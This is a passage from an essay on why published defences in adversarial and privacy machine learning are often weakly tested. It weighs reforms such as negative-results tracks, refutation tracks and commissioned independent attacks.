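Trap-MID leaked more under the better attack than an undefended model did under the standard one. Leakage rose by 1.16 to 6.59 times for every model on this collection except one, which its developers built as a research tool rather than a practical defence.

The largest figure warrants some caution. On a second collection, leakage from NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%, while leakage from the undefended model rose from 45.9% to 69.5%. The standard attack was therefore weak even against an undefended model, and so were the evaluations of developers who relied on it.

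NegLS is also the best single case for the view that evaluation is hard. Its developers had tried a higher learning rate and one of the alternative losses that Smith and colleagues later used, but never the two together. The 69.2% came from a related loss, so the combination they missed might have revealed a smaller rise. They clearly tried to break their own defence, but someone who badly wanted to break it would probably have tried the combination too, so even this well-documented case doesn't rule out an effect of incentives.

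Weak evaluation also occurs in privacy research, so the problem isn't limited to adversarial images. This doesn't show whether the difficulty of testing or the reward system explains the problem, because privacy tests are also hard and their developers face similar rewards. The evidence from the two fields also isn't fully independent, since Tramèr led the 2020 study of image defences and co-wrote the 2024 study of privacy.

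### Changing the rewards

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) makes the proposal that is easiest to adopt. It suggests that reviewers ask themselves whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had "done a worse job". For a defence, a worse job might mean leaving out the strongest attack. If a reviewer would accept a paper that reports 80% accuracy under a weak attack but reject the same paper once it adds a strong attack and reports 30%, the reviewer is punishing the better test. But the 30% may be a good reason to reject the defence, so the question helps only if a conference will publish well-tested failures.

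Outlets for such failures have a mixed record. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a journal devoted to negative results in language processing and machine learning had seen little activity in recent years. Workshops have done better. NeurIPS has hosted one called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", and the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP was still inviting papers in 2026, including ones on faults in LLM judges. But a workshop paper usually counts for less in a career than a main conference paper, so publishing a failed defence at a workshop does little for a researcher's career.

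NeurIPS (2026), a leading conference, went further in April by adding "Negative Results" to the contribution types that authors can select for its main programme. The category is for papers that help readers understand a negative result, and it sets a high bar for significance and originality. It may therefore do little for defences. Carlini's main complaint in 2020 was that defences kept failing in the same ways, so a team that discovers gradient masking in its own defence would hardly have an original result, even if the finding is useful.

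In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding researchers who check others' work by giving papers that find errors in earlier ones a prominent venue. They include a sample submission about a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025. The track would address the shortage of re-tests more directly than a category for negative results. But successful attacks on well-known defences already get published, so the track would matter most for routine checks, including those that confirm the original score.

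A conference could also require an independent attack before it accepts a defence. At Carlini's best pace of two and a half hours each, one expert would need about five weeks to attack 80 defences. The 2020 study suggests that the work would take much longer. If its four researchers had worked full time for their two months, one person working at their pace would need about four years. Automated attackers could reduce this time. The defence's developers would also need a chance to reply, because Zhang and colleagues learned from their own error that adaptive attacks "can contain their own bugs".

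There have been only partial trials. RobustBench takes control of the standard test away from developers but doesn't require an adaptive attack. NeurIPS held robustness competitions in 2017 and 2018, but Croce and colleagues criticise them for capturing only the best defences available at a fixed deadline. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* points to AI-Guardian, a flawed defence that improved after publication because its developers worked with the people who attacked it.

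None of these trials measured whether developers tested their defences harder as a result. A conference could test this by announcing a year ahead that it would commission attacks on defences in some subject areas but not others. Outside experts could later attack a random sample of defences from each group and compare how far the scores fell below the published ones.
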